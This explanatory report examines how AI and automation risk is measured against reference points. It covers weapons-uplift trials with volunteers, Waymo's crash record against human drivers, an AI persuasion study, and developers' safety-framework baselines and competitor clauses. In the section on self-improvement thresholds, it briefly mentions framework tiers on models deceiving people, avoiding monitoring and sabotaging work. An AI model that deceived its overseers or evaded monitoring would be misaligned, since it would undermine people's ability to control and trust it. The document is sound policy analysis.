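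In a larger study of planning, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, asked 527 non-experts to play an attacker and write a plan involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. One group planned with a search engine, a second planned with a model that had not yet been released, and a third began with the search engine and revised its plans with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

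Before collecting data, Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift as a statistically significant increase in at least one score, by 10% or more of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this definition. Yet specialists rated at least some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four domains, between 19% and 69% of the time. An assessment of the instructions alone would have raised concern in every domain. After further safety training and changes to the content filter, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

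Developers' own trials remain small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders counted how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contained. Any one of these failures would ruin the procedure.

The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than a control group of six people with only the internet. This was still far from the average of under 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable. People using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, but those using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Opus 4.5 may not have been the better model, because its users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, the gap could also be due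 to chance.

Some newer tests have no control arm. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that two-person teams using Claude Mythos 5 took 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease. The reference was graders' estimate that this would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. By September, Anthropic had said that it might omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results were unlikely to change its assessment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* encouraged the company to scale up its tests with people.

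In cybersecurity, testing the model alone can understate what it adds, which is the opposite of the problem in Zhang and colleagues' biology tests. In one run in *Beyond Automation*, the AI agent worked alone on the same network with the same budget and failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. The agent might still help a human tester who can do the steps it can't, so the study has an arm that combines the two.

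### How much 40 people can show

Suppose that 5 of 20 people succeed at a task without a model and 12 of 20 succeed with it. The success rates are 25% and 60%, so the difference is 35 percentage points and the ratio is 2.4. Another 40 people would produce somewhat different numbers, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how much the estimate could be off. For the ratio, the usual method is to work with its logarithm, whose standard error is

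√(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/5 − 1/20) ≈ 0.43

Dividing and multiplying 2.4 by e^(1.96 × 0.43), or about 2.3, gives an interval of roughly 1.0 to 5.6. The table also includes the odds ratio, which many researchers report. The odds are successes divided by failures, so they are 12/8 with the model and 5/15 without it.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 35 points | 6 to 64 points |
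| Ratio | 2.4 | 1.0 to 5.6 |
| Odds ratio | 4.5 | 1.2 to 17 |

If a developer's limit is a fivefold increase in the success rate, this study can't show whether the model exceeds it, because the interval includes 5. At the interval's lower end, the model makes almost no difference. With 100 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.6 to 3.5, and the developer could conclude that the model was below the limit.

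Whether a developer releases the model after the small study depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that blocks a model only when a study proves a fivefold increase would release this one, but a developer that requires a study to rule out a fivefold increase would have to test more people first. Under the first rule, a smaller study makes release easier, because it rarely proves anything. Gupta and colleagues' requirement of statistical significance has the same weakness, although their study was large enough to find one effect.

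The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. If a quarter of people succeed without the model, no model could produce a fivefold increase, because five times 25% is 125%. The interval extends beyond 5 only because the true rate without the model might be well below 25%. On a very hard task, the control arm may have no successes, which makes the ratio undefined.

Which of two models fails can depend on whether the limit is a ratio or a difference. Suppose one model raises the success rate on one task from 1% to 6%, and another raises it on a different task from 40% to 70%. A fivefold limit would block only the first model, while a 20-point limit would block only the second. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the first model would add 50 successes and the second 300.

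Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. They put accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of 12 percentage points. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the ratio for the core tasks is very uncertain. The difference is less uncertain, and a standard calculation from their counts gives a range from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. If the limit were a 10-point rise, their trial would be large enough to show that 2025 models stayed below it.

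### The vanishing control group

Anthropic measures biological uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Recreating those conditions is becoming harder, and blocking chatbots is not enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that AI generates a growing share of online content.

Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use a search setting that leaves out AI summaries. Hong and colleagues went further by supplying the computers and phones and filtering the network, but 4 of their 76 control participants later admitted to occasionally using AI for the study. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. Such control is much harder when people work at home for several days. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone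 can open a chatbot after hours.

If people in the control arm secretly use AI, the model looks less helpful than it is. In the example with 40 people, suppose that a quarter of the control arm used the model and did as well as the treatment arm. The control arm's expected success rate would rise from 25% to about 34%, and the ratio would fall from 2.4 to about 1.8. The people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring the control arm, or offering an amnesty after the study so that researchers could exclude data from people who admitted to cheating.

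Even if nobody in the control arm uses AI during a trial, their earlier use may affect the results. Some may have learned relevant science from a chatbot years earlier, which would raise their scores, while others may be out of practice at searching without one, which would lower their scores. Researchers could instead reuse the results of an old control arm, but the trials with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show that small changes in conditions make separate trials hard to compare.

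The alternative is a post-AI baseline, in which the control arm can use any AI that is already widely available. This is easier to arrange and closer to how people now work, but the baseline changes with each new model release. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, because many small changes can add up to a large one without being noticed.

### From volunteers to attackers

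Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use other participants as stand-ins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most laboratory studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and familiar with AI. A real attacker might be less capable than these students, or might have years to practise and several accomplices, so the studies could overestimate or underestimate how much a model would help.

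Researchers also learn little about rare individuals from an average over volunteers. If one person in 1,000 could cause a catastrophe with a model's help but not without it, a trial with 153 people would probably include none of them, even though a handful of such people could account for most of the risk.

The tasks are also incomplete. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and tested each stage separately, so participants didn't have to buy equipment unnoticed or carry the work through from start to finish. The specialists in Gupta and colleagues' study had to guess whether plans would work, because carrying them out would have been unethical. A trial can cover only a few of the ways to cause harm, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

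Uplift is only one input to a risk estimate. A trial mostly helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks this chance down by the steps of an attack. Experts still have to estimate the number of attempts and the damage a successful one would cause.

A trial also measures how well people use a model soon after they receive it, while a release decision may have effects for years. If a company publishes a model's weights, people can keep learning to use it and building tools around it long after the trial ends. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that researchers often confuse the short-term and long-term questions.

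## What happens when the reference is a human or an existing system?

Researchers who study biological weapons have to infer harm from how well volunteers do at stand-in tasks, but those who study driverless cars can count crashes, which are common enough to measure. The person who would otherwise be driving is an obvious reference.

Two established rules compare a new system with what it replaces. One is GAMAB, the European transport principle that a new system must be globally at least as good as the existing one. The word "globally" allows trade-offs, so the new system may have more accidents of one type if it has enough fewer of the others. The other rule is the "positive risk balance" of German policy. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links it to recommendations that a German ethics commission made in June 2017, and describes it as a requirement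 to do statistically better than human drivers. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the reference is a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, which is harder to beat than the average car on the road. Two regulators who both require a positive risk balance could therefore disagree about the same robotaxi. Neither rule limits total risk, whereas principles such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") try to.

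### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
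|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated from those counts, on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly. Chance adds little uncertainty to that rate because people drive billions of miles a year in these areas, but the adjustments used to estimate it add more.

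Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. About 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

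The location of the reference drivers matters even more. By Waymo's calculation, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported human crashes, the researchers removed crashes from the automated vehicles' total rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Of these, 64 happened during about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024,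 a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so the ratio was 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

The two analyses use very different human rates for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it gets most of its passengers. With Teoh and colleagues' figure and the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's current injury rate would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting probably gives a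 fairer comparison for a car that operates in those districts, but it makes the result depend heavily on a model of local risk.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes nearly doubles the apparent risk of human driving. Waymo points out that the 5.9 million crashes US police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so only the second figure is comparable to its crash rate.

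### Which human driver?

The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, texting or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues note that it represents how people actually drive, not how well they could, and that a robotaxi with a lower rate is not necessarily safe. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles but have half of all crashes. The other drivers' crash rate is then 0.5/0.9, or about 56% of the average. A robotaxi with 30% fewer crashes per mile than average would have about 26% more than an attentive, sober driver. One with 82% fewer than average would still have about 68% fewer than that driver.

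The best argument for using the average human driver as the reference is that it measures the effect on current road deaths and injuries. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. But if a robotaxi replaces a sober taxi driver, the average driver's record understates how safe the trip would otherwise have been.

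In a narrower comparison, the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Using a harder reference barely changed the result. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features.

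*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) is an early comparison of robotaxis with professional drivers. It puts the crash rate of Uber drivers in San Francisco at 15.5 per million miles. Waymo's driverless pilot had a rate of 14.1, but over only about a million miles, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Cruise had rates of 58.6 and 63.9 in two phases of driverless operation, around four times the Uber rate. Some of the gap between Cruise and Uber may reflect reporting, because robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts.

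Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. For tests before release, Waymo uses a computer model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired and eyes on the conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo puts its software and the model through the same simulated emergencies, such as another driver running a red light. Within each group of similar emergencies, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model, so good results with cars can't compensate for bad results with cyclists.

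NIEON is a demanding reference that no real person matches, since everyone looks away from the road at times. The model can also try braking, swerving left and swerving right and keep the best result, whereas a person has to pick one. When NIEON replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake in simulations of real fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. But Waymo, which has to pass the test, can also make it harder or easier by changing the model's reaction time. It uses a faster reaction for emergencies with pedestrians and cyclists.

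### Competent, careful and late to brake

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over driving within a motorway lane. Such a system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation provides two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver to help judge which collisions are preventable. If the modelled driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated system should avoid it too.

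The first model detects a car in the next lane only when it moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the danger.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in the United States in which another car had cut in sharply. It replaced the real driver's braking in each recording with the model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

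| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braking compared with the real driver | Later in 27 of 34 cases | Earlier in 28 of 38 cases |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

(The first model did not brake in the other four cases, none of which ended in a crash.)

The real drivers avoided all 38 crashes. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably average drivers or slightly worse, although the sample left out drivers who were in danger because they were distracted. An automated system could therefore match the first model and still crash where ordinary people would not. The second model is too cautious, and in one case it braked for a car two lanes away. Because it slows down for every small wobble, it may avoid crashes that even a careful person could not. The regulation would then hold an automated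 system to a higher standard than the one written in it.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the results also depend on how testers reduce real traffic to a few numbers for the simulation. Researchers can improve the models of human driving. For example, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) fits a newer model to data on how people brake in simulators and on real roads. But even with a perfect model of ordinary driving, regulators would still have to decide how much better than ordinary the reference should be.

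### What an average can hide

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 48% of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes no difference.

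One possible explanation is that robotaxis brake abruptly and shift some of the risk to the people behind them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of this in crashes involving several companies' driverless cars. These cars were stationary at impact in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. But in rear-end crashes, where the explanation matters most, they were stationary slightly less often than human-driven cars, so the data don't support it there.

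A system can also be safer than humans on average but more dangerous to one group. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. So even with an overall reduction of 68%, the danger to cyclists could have been more than three times as high as with human drivers. Waymo's larger dataset has since made this unlikely, with 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

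Empty cars complicate the comparison in another way, because a crash can't injure a passenger who isn't there. According to Jang, 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap is a real benefit, because fewer people get hurt, but it isn't evidence of how safe a passenger is.

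Robotaxis can also add traffic. Waymo argues that this would cancel its safety benefit only if total mileage rose by more than 80%. That threshold doesn't follow from the crash rates, because if robotaxis replaced all human driving, total mileage would have to rise more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. But a ride that replaces a walk or a bus journey prevents no car crash and may cause one. By Waymo's figures, its service reduces injury crashes if at least 18% of its miles replace human-driven ones. Waymo probably meets that condition easily, but crash rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

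Rare events are even harder to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about one every 50 million miles. Waymo's record of none in 50 million miles therefore proves little. Even 271 million miles would produce only about six at the human rate, and Waymo says it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

A single new kind of failure also barely changes an average. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues list this among the crashes that shut down whole driverless programmes. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other, but a bad software update could affect a whole fleet on the same day. Waymo's totals combine all its past software versions, so they can't rule out such a failure in the next one. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to decide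 on releases.

### Persuading people

A study of persuasion shows more clearly how the choice of human affects a result, because it compared AI with several groups of people at the same task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

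| Human reference | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI was almost three times as persuasive as ordinary people and about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters. Comparing it only with ordinary people would have exaggerated its lead over skilled persuaders and left open whether it had one. Under a rule that allowed AI a lead of at most 5 points, it would fail against the first three groups and pass against the debaters.

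In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers, although the fundraisers' firm had years of experience raising money for that charity.

AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This test helps explain the lead, but a political campaign would have no reason to limit its AI this way. The study tested only text, which may not suit people who are used to persuading others in person.

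After a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. But a comparison per conversation leaves out the number of conversations. A debater can hold only a few at once, while a campaign could run thousands of copies of a model, so AI could change far more minds even if each conversation were only as persuasive as a debater's. Whether this is harmful depends partly on what the AI conversations replace. Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones.

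### When nobody knows the right answer

Crashes and donations are easy to count, but an organisation that uses AI to evaluate bids for contracts may never learn which bid was best. For such cases, the MARIA method compares the AI system with the process it replaces on three measures that don't require knowing the right answer. Predictability is how consistently each one decides, capability is how well each can do what the task demands, and interaction dominance is which one does better when they compete directly, for example in a simulated game.

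These comparisons are informative only if the qualities they measure are associated with good decisions. The method also assumes that the existing process is acceptable, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many such processes never went through formal certification. Outside suppliers may also change the underlying model without notice, so the organisation has to repeat the comparison.

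An organisation can assume less if it counts how often an AI system and the existing human panel disagree. Suppose that each accepts or rejects the same 200 bids, that every bid has a right answer, and that they disagree on 16, or 8%. Wherever they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points. Exactly one of them is right about each of the 16, so experts need to examine only those bids to find out which made fewer mistakes, even if both were wrong about all the other 184.

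## Which references do company rules and laws use?

For carmakers seeking approval, UN Regulation 157 specifies how well the reference driver brakes. Developers of frontier models mostly choose the reference themselves, in safety frameworks that describe when a model needs stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to what competitors' models can do.

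These frameworks use comparisons in two places. Some capability thresholds include a comparison, so a model crosses the threshold only if it helps people more than the reference would. Other comparisons are in clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards for a model that has already crossed a threshold if a rival's model is just as capable and less well protected.

### Before AI and after it

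Alaga and Chen's distinction between pre-AI and post-AI baselines, from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, is a useful way to sort the thresholds. Simple arithmetic connects the two baselines:

R(new) − R(pre-AI) = [R(new) − R(post-AI)] + [R(post-AI) − R(pre-AI)]

In the invented example of the dangerous task, novices' success is 20 points higher with the new model than without AI. The rival's model, which people already have, accounts for 18 of those points, and the new model adds the other 2. A developer needs to report both the 20 and the 2 for readers to see how much AI has raised the risk in total and how much this release would add.

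The choice of reference matters most once one dangerous model is available. Under a pre-AI threshold, every later model of the same ability also crosses the threshold, whoever releases it, so a company needs a separate clause if it wants to relax its safeguards in response to rivals. Under a post-AI threshold, only the first such model crosses, because it then becomes part of the reference for later models. A rival's release therefore raises the company's threshold automatically, without a separate clause.

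### The reference in each threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest pre-AI baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the reference is a person with a search engine and no chatbot.

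OpenAI also uses 2021 to help decide which dangers its framework covers. One of its five criteria is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI. OpenAI applies this to the scale, the attacker and the cost as well as the type of harm, so an attack that only a government could have carried out in 2021 can count as new if a model enables a small group to carry it out.

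The cybersecurity threshold is less precise. A model is "High" if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, but OpenAI gives no year for "existing". If criminals already had a tool that removed a bottleneck, a new model with the same ability might not count as removing it. The higher "Critical" cybersecurity threshold needs no reference. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

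The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

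This baseline is pre-AI in Alaga and Chen's sense, although GPT-4 was among the best models of 2023. For biology, using 2021 or 2023 as the baseline probably makes little difference, since OpenAI's small trial with GPT-4 found no significant benefit. For programming, where early chatbots were more obviously useful, the choice of year could change the result.

Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns known types of weapon, applies to models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The policy gives no reference year for this threshold, so a reader of the threshold alone couldn't tell whether the help has to be significant compared with a search engine or with last year's chatbot. In practice, Anthropic has used trials in which the control group had only the internet.

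Amazon's framework of February 2025 leaves the same question open. Its test is whether a model would help people substantially more than public research or "existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" could include other AI models, although the example of internet search suggests a pre-AI baseline. Amazon uses the same words for cyberattacks as for weapons.

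Microsoft's text from the same month clearly uses a post-AI reference. The company considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". Microsoft does not name models that people can reach only through a company's own service, although these could also be "available tools". Naming open-weight models makes some sense, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

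Meta's framework, also from February 2025, has the most demanding test of the six. A model meets its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Like other but-for tests, this one handles overdetermination badly. If two models could each enable the same attack, removing just one would not prevent it, so neither meets the threshold. Read literally, the test would even exempt a new Meta model if Meta's previous model could already enable the same attack. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

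The table sorts the six frameworks by the reference each one uses in its wording. The Google DeepMind entry is based on a passage about security, meaning protection against theft of a model's weights.

| Developer and version | Reference | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | Pre-AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For new types of weapon, a world with only the best models of 2023 | Pre-AI |
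| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Post-AI |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Post-AI |

### Researchers and past progress as references

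Some dangers need a reference other than a search engine. For example, AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody has time to deal with the consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure this danger against human researchers or earlier rates of progress.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with what they could do in 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks instead of about twenty.

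Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. If effective scale (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year at double speed. At OpenAI's much higher threshold of five times normal speed, it would grow 9^5, or about 59,000-fold. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI measures the time between model generations rather than effective scale.

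Anthropic also measures a doubling in the rate of progress against two references. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for much of the doubling. Alternatively, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

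The two references can give different results. Suppose growth in computing power stalls and, without AI, progress would slow from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The company's rate of progress is the same as in the past, but compared with what would have happened without AI, it gets two years' worth of progress in one, since 9 = 3 × 3.

When Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026, it decided that this case would not count. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate may never speed up. Theories of harm also disagree over this choice between a counterfactual and a temporal baseline. Anthropic's decision fits the threshold's stated purpose, but in this example AI would already be responsible for half of the progress, and the company would depend heavily on AI's work. Anthropic covers the danger of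 sabotage by such systems under a separate threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, also uses human experts as the reference in part. Its three tiers for loss of control range from a model that is worse than expert humans at complex tasks to one that is better than the best experts at most of those tasks. The tiers also describe how well a model can deceive people and avoid monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. For weapons, the middle tier repeats the 2021 baseline. A model in the lowest tier offers minimal advantage over public information and search engines, or a little help to experts.

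### Lowering safeguards because a rival has weaker ones

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a reckless developer whose work was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Williams and colleagues note that even then, Anthropic would have acted only in consultation with government authorities.

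The October 2024 revision replaced the emergency with a much more ordinary condition. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. This clause stayed in force until February 2026.

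OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 but added one in April 2025, in a section called "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area if it

- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
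- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 80%. The last condition would let OpenAI's rate fall to 81% but not to 80%. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on the condition about overall risk, for which OpenAI gives no figure. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a company can know enough about a competitor's model to confirm the comparison.

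The same framework includes a less visible comparison that has no such conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, advises on whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. It must consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", based on rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. Competitors' conduct can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without a formal adjustment or an announcement.

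Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, didn't refer to rivals. The February 2025 version made the company's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company removed that line in September 2025. The newer text still allows lower security for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. It also describes some other safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote don't require the company to confirm a comparison or announce a change.

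The companies with post-AI thresholds have even less to announce. Under Meta's wording, a rival's release can keep a model from ever crossing the threshold, so Meta has no required safeguards to lower. OpenAI's clause is stricter than Meta's framework in this respect, although its conditions make it look more permissive.

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses by arguing that stricter safeguards at one company would do little to reduce total risk. This is true only if attackers switch to the less protected model.

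### Anthropic's new policy

The old policy had an absolute aim. Anthropic describes it as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The clause about competitors was an exception to this rule.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the rule. It argued that developers face a collective action problem, because if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

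The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is that developers should make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations but doesn't commit to following all of them if others don't.

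Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It has also committed to saying when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors' models already do. Anthropic therefore still describes risk in absolute terms, but its decision no longer depends on a fixed limit.

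Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" only for arguments that its systems matter less because other AI systems pose risks anyway. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, the report must also cover

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors,
- how this comparison affected the decision,
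- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. The passage Williams and colleagues quote from the old clause doesn't include this step. But the old clause required that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the new policy has no condition that specific.

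Comparisons with competitors can also make the new policy stricter. An appendix lists commitments for different situations, most of them about "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in building a highly capable model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary |
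| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
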